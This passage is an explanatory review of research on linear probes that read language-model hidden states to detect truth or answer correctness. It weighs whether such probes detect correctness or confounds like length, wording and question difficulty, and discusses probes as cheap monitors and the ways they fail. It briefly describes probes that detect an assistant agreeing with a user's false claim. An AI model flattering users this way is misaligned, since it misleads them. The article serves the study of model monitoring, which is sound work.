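# Do linear probes on language models detect correctness or surface style?

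## What a probe reads, and what can stand in for correctness

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity, without changing the network, to find out what information that activity holds. Many recent probes try to predict whether a sentence given to a language model is true, or whether an answer the model has just given is right. They often score well, and a reliable one would take little computation to monitor deployed models for mistakes that nobody has time to check. But correct answers also differ from wrong ones in other ways. They may be shorter, more neatly laid out, or responses to easier questions, and a probe will use whatever differences separate its training examples. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the successful probes detect correctness or these other differences.

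### Hidden states

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a perceptron step, which transforms each token's list on its own. Both steps add their output to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the result for layer ℓ as

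h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + perceptron output

This list, h_ℓ, is the token's hidden state at layer ℓ, also called its activation. Qwen3-14B, the open model examined in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state, so a 100-token prompt produces about twenty million numbers. A researcher has to choose a layer and a token. For a single sentence, the end is a natural choice because the model has processed the whole sentence by then. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the hidden state over the closing punctuation mark.

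### Fitting the probe

A linear probe turns a hidden state h into a score by a weighted sum:

s = w·h + b

The weights w have as many entries as the hidden state, and b is a constant. w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a hidden state lies. If the labels are true and false, or correct and wrong, w is a candidate "truth direction". More complex probes exist, but Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give the usual reason for using linear ones, which is that a weighted sum, unlike a large network, is unlikely to solve the task by itself.

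There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression squeezes the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. With y = 1 for a correct example and y = 0 for a wrong one, the quantity to minimise is

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The last term penalises large weights. Without it, the probe can fit chance patterns in the data, because a hidden state may have more entries than the dataset has examples.

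The other method needs no optimisation. Take the average hidden state of the correct examples, μ⁺, subtract the average of the wrong ones, μ⁻, and use the difference as the direction:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. Its direction can differ from the one logistic regression finds. Logistic regression uses every training example to separate the classes, so it can find a better dividing direction than the class averages give, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. But according to Marks and Tegmark, if a second feature varies independently of truth in the data and its direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression will tilt w away from that feature to reduce the interference. The resulting probe classifies well, but w does not point along the truth direction. The difference of means does not tilt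 this way, because a feature unrelated to truth averages out.

That last step fails once the second feature *is* related to the label. If the hidden state is the sum of a truth part, a length part and noise, and correct answers are shorter on average, then μ⁺ − μ⁻ equals the truth direction plus the average difference in length times the length direction. The formula doesn't show which part is which. Logistic regression has the same problem, because length now helps it predict the label. Paired examples help, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting within pairs cancels whatever the two members share. Any differences between them besides correctness remain.

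### Scoring the probe

Most of the studies at issue report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct example a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, describe the calculation used in medicine, which pairs every positive case with every negative case and finds the share of pairs in which the positive case scores higher. A perfect probe scores 1.0, random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a probe that puts most pairs in the wrong order scores below 0.5. AUROC requires no cut-off between "correct" and "wrong", and having few correct answers in a dataset does not by itself raise or lower it.

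A probe should be tested on examples that weren't used to fit it. With a single dataset, the standard method is cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, five parts, fits the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. This shows whether a probe has memorised its training examples, but not whether it relies on a shortcut present in all five parts.

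Sahoo and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-14B's hidden states distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. Following common practice, they took 250 questions of each kind from a different benchmark. Under five-fold cross-validation, a logistic-regression probe at layer 32 classified the three kinds with 100% accuracy. The same sort of probe, trained to identify the benchmark each question came from, also scored 100%. This was inevitable because the two sets of labels were equivalent. For example, the "deductive" questions were exactly those from LogiQA. The benchmarks also differed in format, with four answer options for the deductive and inductive questions and two for the abductive ones. Cross-validation on those 750 questions therefore could not show whether a probe detected the type of reasoning or the style of the benchmark.

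Testing a probe on a different dataset is more demanding than testing it on held-out examples from the same one. Marks and Tegmark did both. They fitted each probe on a random 80% of one dataset, tested it on the remaining 20%, and then tested it on the whole of other datasets with other topics and sentence structures. A probe's performance on data or tasks it never trained on is called its transfer, and much of the disagreement about probes starts with it.

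### Two targets

Research on probes uses "truth" for two different labels. Statement truth is a property of a sentence given to the model. For example, "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false regardless of who wrote it or why. Answer correctness is a property of the model's own answer to a question. Marks and Tegmark studied only statement truth, and they explicitly do not count "What country is Paris in? France" as having a truth value.

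A researcher who writes statements from a template can keep their length and format almost constant, but one who collects a model's own answers gets whatever lengths, layouts and levels of confidence the model produced, on questions of unequal difficulty. A confound is a feature that correlates with the label in the data and so lets a probe succeed without detecting the property of interest.

For statements, negation and typical wording are the obvious candidates to stand in for correctness. A true sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France" is also a likely sequence of words, so a probe might be responding to likelihood instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and the log-probability of the text in LLaMA-2-70B. It was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish–English translations. When "not" was inserted, the correlations became −0.63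 and −0.89, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". So they also trained probes to detect likelihood, using text that had nothing to do with facts, in which the final token was either the model's first choice or its hundredth. These probes were accurate on the plain translation statements but did worse than guessing on datasets where likelihood and truth diverge.

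Several features of an answer can stand in for its correctness. Length comes first because its relation to correctness is strong and common. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses per question from two small reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. Wrong responses were longer on average for both models on both sets. On the harder set, one model averaged about 2,460 tokens when right and 6,106 when wrong. The narrowest gap was 667 tokens when right and 842 when wrong. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same tendency in nearly all the models it covered. The tendency held even among responses well short of the length limit, so answers cut off at the limit cannot fully explain it.

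Difficulty probably explains much of the link between length and errors, since hard questions draw both longer responses and more wrong ones. When Su and colleagues compared the ten responses to the same question, the relation was less simple. In three of the four combinations, accuracy rose with length at first and then fell. Difficulty can also help a probe independently of length, because a hidden state may encode what sort of question the model is answering. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers repeatedly, hidden states predicted whether an answer would be correct, before the model had stated it, with an AUROC of 0.758. The depth of the required proof and the length of the prompt together reached 0.686 without any access to the model.

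Format and tone can also stand in for correctness, through features such as a tidy final line, a numbered derivation, a hedge, or a cheerful opening. So can the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the tokens it wrote. Confidence is hard to classify because it isn't a surface feature of the text, but it isn't correctness either, since a model can give high probability to a wrong answer.

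The labels can also carry a confound. Researchers with thousands of answers to grade usually use an automatic rule or another language model. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) examines scores meant to show how unsure a model is. It shows that if length affects both the score and the grader, AUROC shifts in a consistent direction, which more data will not correct, and can favour the wrong method. The paper hypothesises that vocabulary and writing style may have the same effect when a language model does the grading, but it has direct evidence only for length.

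### How much length alone can do

Suppose that correct answers in some dataset are on average one standard deviation shorter than wrong ones, and that lengths in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. Suppose also that a "probe" reads only length and gives shorter answers higher scores.

Draw one correct and one wrong answer. Their scores differ on average by one standard deviation, in the right direction. Each of the two lengths varies independently, so the variance of the difference is twice the variance of a single length, and its standard deviation is √2 times as large. The chance that the difference comes out positive is therefore

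AUROC = Φ(1/√2) ≈ Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For a gap of d standard deviations the formula is Φ(d/√2), which Austin and Steyerberg derive and check by simulation; it holds up reasonably well for several distributions that are not normal. A gap of half a standard deviation gives 0.64, and a gap of two gives 0.92. Their own data contain a case much like the invented one. Among 9,298 heart-attack patients, age by itself predicted death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.759.

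Here, a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.76 without any information about correctness. That would be a respectable result for a correctness probe, and cross-validation would confirm the score.

On a dataset where correct answers are longer by one standard deviation, perhaps because working things out in full helps on the task, the same calculation with the sign reversed gives the probe an AUROC of Φ(−1/√2), about 0.24. Such reversals do occur. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports 237 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response to the same question. The final answer came later in the correct response in 78% of them, so a rule favoring the response with the earlier final answer would have got most pairs wrong.

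A score of 0.24 is more informative than a score of 0.5. A probe that has found nothing relevant orders pairs at random and scores near 0.5. If the test set is reasonably large and its labels aren't reversed, a probe that scores well below 0.5 must be picking up something related to the new labels, but with the opposite sign. That is a good reason to look for a feature whose relation to correctness differs between the two datasets.

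A score of 0.5 has more than one possible cause. Suppose the hidden states carry a real correctness signal and an independent length signal, and each separates correct from incorrect answers by one standard deviation. A difference-of-means probe weights them equally and scores Φ(1), or 0.84, on its own dataset. If length stops predicting correctness but still varies as much, the score drops to 0.69. If the relation between length and correctness reverses, the two signals cancel and the probe scores exactly 0.5, even though it still uses the correctness signal.

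### Older warnings

A probe can perform well even when the network has learned nothing. This problem has been known since *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes for image classifiers. In the paper's first example, an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the randomly set layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

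In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's score might come from the probe itself. They trained probes to label words with parts of speech, using the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary got a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. They called this 26-point gap selectivity. Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely changed its score on the real task (97.3%) but raised its control score to 92.8%, which reduced selectivity to 4.5 points. This is a strong argument for linear probes, though the 71.2% control score shows that they can also memorise a good deal.

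Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, added two cautions that apply to probes for correctness. First, a probe shows what information a hidden state contains, but the model may never use that information. Second, control tasks suit properties of single words, and it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences, which matters here because correctness is a property of a whole answer.

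Random-label controls also fail to catch a probe that reads only length. Random labels have no connection with length, so the probe would do badly on them, show high selectivity, and pass. Catching it requires a control designed for the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run, and earlier positions succeed more often. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat it, by 0.284 AUROC on average for one model and 0.263 for the other. The corresponding tools for length, format and wording are residualising and minimal pairs. Residualising subtracts from the hidden states whatever a regression on those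 features can predict. Minimal pairs share every word except the ones that decide the label.

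## The view that probes find a general signal of truth

The strongest interpretation of the successful probes is that capable language models represent truth in general: their hidden states contain one direction along which true sentences differ from false ones, whatever the topic or grammar, and a good probe finds it. A probe could still fail on new data because its training data led it to another direction or because the model is too weak to have a general one, so such a failure doesn't refute the view by itself. If the view is right, probes should transfer better when their training data are more varied and when the model is more capable.

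### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made an early argument for a truth direction without using labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They started from the observation that a claim and its negation have opposite truth values, a constraint that few other features are likely to satisfy. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No".

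The method first subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the most prominent difference within a pair would be the answer word itself, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains. A probe then gives each text a probability p of being true, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

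[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so it can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Replacing each probability p with 1 − p in a perfectly consistent probe leaves the loss unchanged.

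The constraint also doesn't single out truth, since any property that flips between the two members of every pair satisfies it. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues constructed settings where unsupervised methods found a different prominent feature instead of knowledge. The research group EleutherAI notes that the results of contrast-consistent search vary greatly between runs, datasets and models. Most later work on the truth direction went back to using labels, but the idea of pairing claims with their opposites remained in use.

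### Statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark applied that idea to the LLaMA-2 models, using labelled statements. They wrote simple datasets on unrelated topics: which countries cities are in, what Spanish words mean, and which of two numbers is larger ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). Other datasets negated these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or". Every statement in a dataset followed the same template. They drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones so that a statement ending in "China" would be no more likely to be true than one ending in "Poland". They also tested their probes on three messier datasets from earlier studies, the largest of which had 31,960 statements.

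In the 13B and 70B models (13 and 70 billion parameters), true and false statements within a templated dataset separated clearly along the directions in which the hidden states varied most. Different datasets often separated along the same direction. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements did so in the 70B model, but they separated in opposite directions in the 13B model.

Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that the hidden states may hold a second feature alongside truth, such as how closely two things are associated. Close association goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. If t is the truth direction and a is the association direction, scaled to the size of each difference, the difference of means comes out as

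plain statements: μ⁺ − μ⁻ = t + a

negated statements: μ⁺ − μ⁻ = t − a

Training a probe on equal numbers of both gives the average of the two, which is t. This cancels the unwanted feature, even though the added statements contain no new facts.

Training on opposites improved average accuracy on other datasets. For city statements, most of the gain came on negated translations, so the probes may have partly learned how to handle the word "not". But likelihood cannot explain that gain, because the more likely wording tends to be false in those translations, and probes trained on likelihood did worse than chance on such data.

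The number comparisons contain no "not", but adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements in the training data also helped on datasets that look nothing like either. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the plain translations with more than 95% accuracy. This is impressive transfer between topics, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that probes detect likelihood, because likelihood correlates with truth in plain translations.

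### Changing what the model outputs

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the directions their probes found. To find hidden states that affect the output, they gave LLaMA-2 a prompt ending in "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then copied in hidden states, one at a time, from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The states over the statement's last word and full stop were among those that shifted the model's answer towards "TRUE".

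Next, they moved those states along a probe's direction. They set the size of the step so that, by the probe's own measure, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. The test statements were always translations, whatever the probe's training data. If PD is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements, then the effect on false statements is

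(PD for false statements after the step − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

A value of 0 means the step had no effect. A value of 1 means the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. The results for the 13B model were as follows.

| Training data for the direction | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
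| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 |

A direction fitted to statements about cities changed the model's output about Spanish vocabulary, which is strong evidence that the model uses something common to both topics. The two fitting methods classified translations about equally well, but their directions had very different effects, so high accuracy does not reliably indicate whether a direction affects what the model outputs.

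The last row weakens the case for the general view, because a direction fitted to text likelihood, with no facts involved, worked almost as well as one fitted to cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true translations are also likely ones. The 70B model separates truth from likelihood better. In that model, the step that should make true statements look false had an effect of 0.95 with the direction fitted to cities and their negations, compared with 0.27 with the likelihood direction. Adding "smaller than" statements made probes more accurate on translations but cut the effect of the step in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26, and this result remains unexplained.

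### From statements to answers

All of this concerns short, uncontroversial statements. A general signal should also show up when a model reads an answer to a question, a summary or the end of a story.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a logistic-regression probe for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The probe reached 82% accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suspected that the probe had fitted peculiarities of TruthfulQA, and that training on a variety of datasets would fix this. If each dataset has its own shortcuts, a probe that must work on all of them has to rely on what they share.

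So they collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. They trained on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested on the other eight, which covered question answering from memory, summarisation and sentence completion. Average accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of means. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 65%, and using the answer's probability gave 61%. On another model, Mistral-7B, the difference of means reached 77%.

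Variety mattered much more than volume. Accuracy tended to rise as Liu and colleagues added tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. That fits a simple shared direction, which a probe could find from few examples once the shortcuts stop agreeing with one another. (These probes read a selection of attention outputs, which gave at least three points more than whole hidden states.)

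Still, a probe with 70% accuracy misclassifies three in ten answers, and using varied datasets removes only the shortcuts that differ between them. Where a dataset had no wrong answers, the researchers mostly had GPT-4-turbo write convincing ones, so a probe could score higher on several datasets by detecting GPT-4-turbo's text. That can't fully explain the results, because SciQ (science questions) and Story Cloze (story endings) come with their own wrong answers, and the difference of means scored 83% and 73% on them.

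In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple statements about six topics, including animals, inventors and chemical symbols, and then varied the test. They also checked whether probes could separate true statements from false ones in an untrained model. When Llama-3.1-8B's weights were set at random, four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 AUROC on statements about animals, where 0.5 is chance. With the trained weights, all four scored 1.0, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned in training.

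Earlier probes had often failed on negated statements, and Bao and colleagues argue that the models were the cause. They trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This trend is consistent with a general signal of truth, though the study set a low bar by counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

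With Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements also transferred to compound ones, and on several topics they did better with "and" than with "or". They transferred to MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and to questions about a passage in the prompt. On MMLU, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. This is hard to reconcile with a separate signal for every task, which should give a probe trained on the task a clear advantage. Worked examples in the prompt tended to help. The probes responded to the final question and answer, and on MMLU it made almost no difference whether some of the examples were wrong.

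For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Bao and colleagues used answers that the model itself had produced, so the test covered the correctness of its answers and not just the truth of supplied text. Of all the sampled answers, 55.3% were right. One probe accepted 80.3% of the sampled answers, and 64.1% of the accepted answers were right. So only about 20% of the rejected answers were right, and the probe caught a little over a third of the model's errors. This makes the probe a useful filter, even though it had never been trained on questions. But the questions varied in difficulty, so a probe could have gained some accuracy from the question alone.

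### Why training might produce a truth direction

Language models learn to predict text, much of which is false, so it is not obvious why they would represent truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. True statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model can therefore predict the next claim better if it tracks whether the previous ones were true.

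They looked for this pattern in a corpus of news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Of the events marked with certainty, 2.09% were negative (marked as not having happened). If negative events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be negative 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.09%, about twice that. This support is indirect, because an article that correctly reports that something did not happen also produces a negative event.

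The main evidence is a model small enough to analyse completely. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are right. Otherwise, both are random. Suppose that the model has memorised every correct pair, and that there are very many possible attributes. If it ignores the first pair, it must spread its prediction for the last token between the right attribute and all the others. If it checks the first pair, it knows whether to trust its memory for the second. The average saving in prediction loss is

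H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is 1 bit when half the examples are true, 0.72 when 80% are, and 0.08 when 99% are. The incentive is small when falsehoods are rare, but it does not vanish.

To check a pair, the model compares the attribute it recalls with the one it sees. Let e_x stand for the subject x as an input, u_y for the attribute y as a prediction, and g(x) for the right attribute of x. In the trained model, the subject contributes −α₁e_x + β₁u_g(x), which brings in the recalled attribute and subtracts the subject. The attribute does the reverse: it contributes α₂e_x′ − β₂u_y, where x′ is the subject to which y really belongs. All four coefficients are positive. A later token that attends to both receives the sum

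−α₁e_x + α₂e_x′ + β₁u_g(x) − β₂u_y

If the pair is true, x′ is x and y is g(x), so the terms cancel partly or completely, whereas all four terms remain if the pair is false. The squared length of the sum is therefore 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ smaller for a true pair than for a false one. When every coefficient is 1, the squared length is 0 for a true pair and 4 for a false one.

A linear probe can't detect this difference in length directly, because its score for the sum is one number for the subject plus another for the attribute. The scores of "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" therefore add up to the same total as those of "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", so the true pairs can't both score higher than the false ones. The model then divides each hidden state by its length, as most transformers do in some form. True pairs give shorter states, so the division enlarges whatever else they contain. A component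 that every example shares, such as the marker for a token's position, ends up larger after a true pair than after a false one, and a linear probe can detect that. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear separator exists at the first attribute with the division but not without it. The division also enlarges the prediction for the second attribute, which makes the model more confident after a true statement.

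In training, the model first memorised the facts and only later began to separate true from false. If real models develop the same way, a truth direction should be clearer in models that have learned more, as Bao and colleagues found. Ravfogel and colleagues also report that false text in a prompt biases the later predictions of ordinary pretrained models, as the hypothesis predicts.

The toy model also shows that a narrow sense of "truth" is enough to produce such a direction. There, the true attribute is the one that most often follows the subject, so a falsehood that people repeat more often than its correction would count as true. The direction is general in that it applies to every subject, but it measures whether the text agrees with what the model has memorized.

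### Larger models and unseen relations

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) provide the most extensive evidence on scale. They built a truth dataset of more than 1.1 million statements from Wikidata5M, a large database of facts. The statements come in minimal pairs, such as the true "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the false "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps". Each false answer is correct for some other person or thing, so it is always the right kind of answer.

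The dataset covers 37 relations, such as place of birth, record label and political party, with one template for each. Wu and Wei kept whole relations out of the training data and used them for the test set of 36,000 statements. Marriage is one of the test relations, so the probes judged claims about who is married to whom without having trained on any such claims. A probe therefore needs to transfer what it learned from one kind of fact to another to score well on this test.

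Wu and Wei measure error as 1 − AUROC. Their main probe is linear and combines all layers and tokens, and they compare it with a probe that reads one layer at the last token. With a million training labels, the main probe's error fell from 0.18 for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for the one with 72 billion. In terms of AUROC, that is a rise from 0.82 to 0.944. A power law fits the seven model sizes well:

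E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 0.86.

A second law describes what happens with fewer labels. If D is the number of labels, the error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N), with B = 3,400

With no labels the error is 0.5 (chance), and it falls towards E(N) as labels are added. It has fallen halfway after D = B/√N labels, so larger models need fewer. In the measurements, the smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway and the largest about 240. This law fits less closely than the first. For the 7B model, it gives an error of 0.14 at 10,000 labels, but the measured error reached 0.15 only at around 16,000. Across all 70 measurements, the law was typically off by 0.03 and at worst by 0.115.

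The pattern held in four other model families, though its strength varied. Doubling model size cut the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 but by only 7% in Ministral-3. Error also fell during training. In OLMo-3 7B, the single-layer probe's error dropped from 0.286 after the first 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released base model. Replacing that linear probe with a small neural network did not improve results on average, so a weighted sum seems to be enough to extract the information about these statements in that layer's hidden states.

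The minimal pairs rule out several of the simpler explanations. Both members of a pair have the same subject and template, so neither the topic nor the shared wording can reveal the label. This improves on common practice. On 14 publicly available safety datasets, a classifier that saw only which words and two-word phrases occurred had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. However, in two of the truth dataset's test relations, "given name" and "subclass of", spelling helps reveal the label. For example, "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi" is easy to identify as true. A classifier that read one statement at a time scored 0.85 and 0.61 on those relations, and Wu and Wei kept both in the dataset.

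The pairs can't rule out a signal for which names usually appear together. One test pair contrasts "Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson is married to Russell Edward Brand" with the same claim about Mitzi Green. Hudson is the singer Katy Perry, and many articles mention her with Brand. A model could represent that association without representing whether the sentence is true. She and Brand divorced in 2012, so the label "true" matches the association but not the current facts. All 37 templates are affirmative, so association and truth nearly always agree in this dataset. Marks and Tegmark's negated statements distinguish the two, but only for a few topics and one family of models.

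The size law is also ambiguous, because larger models may represent truth more clearly or may just know more of the facts. In another of Wu and Wei's datasets, a user states one of the same claims, the assistant agrees, and the probe must detect agreement with a false claim. Wu and Wei kept only pairs that a small Qwen2.5 model had judged correctly, so that every model tested would know the facts. Error still fell by a quarter with each doubling of model size, faster than before. But only about 12% of the pairs passed this filter, and a judge answering at random would have passed 25%, so many of them may have passed by luck.

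Wu and Wei also did not test whether probes transfer between their six tasks, which include harmful requests and violations of content policies. They trained and tested each probe on a single task. The scaling laws hold for all six tasks, with different constants, but they could take the same form whether the tasks share one direction or each has its own.

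## The view that each task has its own signal of correctness

Some researchers agree that probes detect correctness but deny that there is a single truth direction. They think a model uses different mechanisms to recall a capital city, work out what a pronoun refers to and solve an arithmetic problem, and that success at each corresponds to a different direction. If so, a probe trained on one task should work on tasks that need similar skills and fail on tasks that don't, even in a capable model. The two main studies behind this view use answers that the models wrote themselves. There is less evidence for a general signal in such answers than in statements supplied to the model.

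### Finding the token that decides the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes on ten datasets for four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They let the models answer freely, so they had to decide which token to probe. Earlier studies mostly used the last token. But if a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues call such words the exact answer tokens. They found them by searching the response for the known right answer or by asking a language model to extract the answer given.

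The table shows AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct on six of the datasets. The first column of results uses the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens, without a probe. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting it into a probability.

| Dataset | Lowest logit | Probe at end of question | Probe at last token | Probe at exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
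| Movies (who played a role) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Winobias (pronouns and job stereotypes) | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Math (arithmetic problems) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Probing at the exact answer token gives the best result in every row, often by a wide margin. A probe that fails at the last token may therefore have been applied to the wrong token.

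The scores at the end of the question give this view less support. At that point the model has written nothing, so the probe can only predict whether the model will get the question right. On IMDB, a probe at that point does almost as well as the best probe. On Winobias, for example, models tend to make mistakes when a pronoun contradicts a stereotype about a job, so a probe could predict errors by detecting such sentences. That probe would be useless on arithmetic. Its signal is specific to the task, but it tracks which questions are hard for the model, so it doesn't show that correctness takes a separate form in each task.

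Comparing several answers to the same question is a better test, because they all share that question's difficulty. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question on TriviaQA, Winobias and Math, and kept the one with the highest probe score. Accuracy rose on all three datasets. The gain was small on questions the model usually got right, but reached 30 to 40 points in some groups where the model was usually wrong or gave varying answers. Those large gains overstate how well the probe works, since questions fall into such groups partly because the model's usual answer is wrong, and a wrong answer is easy to improve on. Still, the overall improvement is good evidence that the probes detect something about the answer itself.

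The signal these probes detect may be closer to uncertainty than to truth. Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes easily recognised questions that drew many different answers from the model (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but had difficulty recognising those on which it kept repeating one wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67).

The labels also call for some caution. For all but one dataset, Orgad and colleagues counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. They checked this rule by hand and found it accurate in almost all cases. However, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that rule-based labels can create a probe signal that survives transfer controls. It also reports that ten features of the visible answer text match or beat probes on hidden states.

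### Transfer between similar tasks

To test transfer to each target dataset, Orgad and colleagues found the token and layer that worked best on it. They then trained a probe at that token and layer on each of the other datasets and tested it on the target. Their score was the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so that a reversed signal would also count as transfer. Most scores were above 0.5, which means little because the measure can't go below 0.5. A reported 0.7 could be an AUROC of 0.3.

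The more informative comparison was with the lowest logit, which probes trained on other datasets rarely beat. Most exceptions occurred when the training and test datasets called for similar skills. One such group was TriviaQA, Movies and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), and a second was Winobias, MNLI and Winogrande (another set of pronoun puzzles). Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" mechanisms for truthfulness.

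This is a sensible practical test, since a probe is unnecessary if it does no better than a number the model already produces. But the threshold differs by dataset. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the logit had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.54 on the three common-sense datasets, so a probe could beat it by doing slightly better than chance. On the three factual datasets the logit scored 0.74 to 0.77, which makes transfer between them more impressive. On IMDB it scored 0.87, so a probe that transferred with an AUROC of 0.8 would have counted as a failure.

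The datasets in each of these groups also share a question format as well as a skill. The factual datasets mostly ask short questions whose answers are names, while Winobias and Winogrande both ask which of two candidates a pronoun refers to. MNLI, which has three fixed labels, is the best evidence that skill matters apart from format. Neither skill nor format explains why transfer between TriviaQA and Math depended on which dataset supplied the training data, and Orgad and colleagues leave this transfer asymmetry unexplained.

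### Comparing the directions themselves

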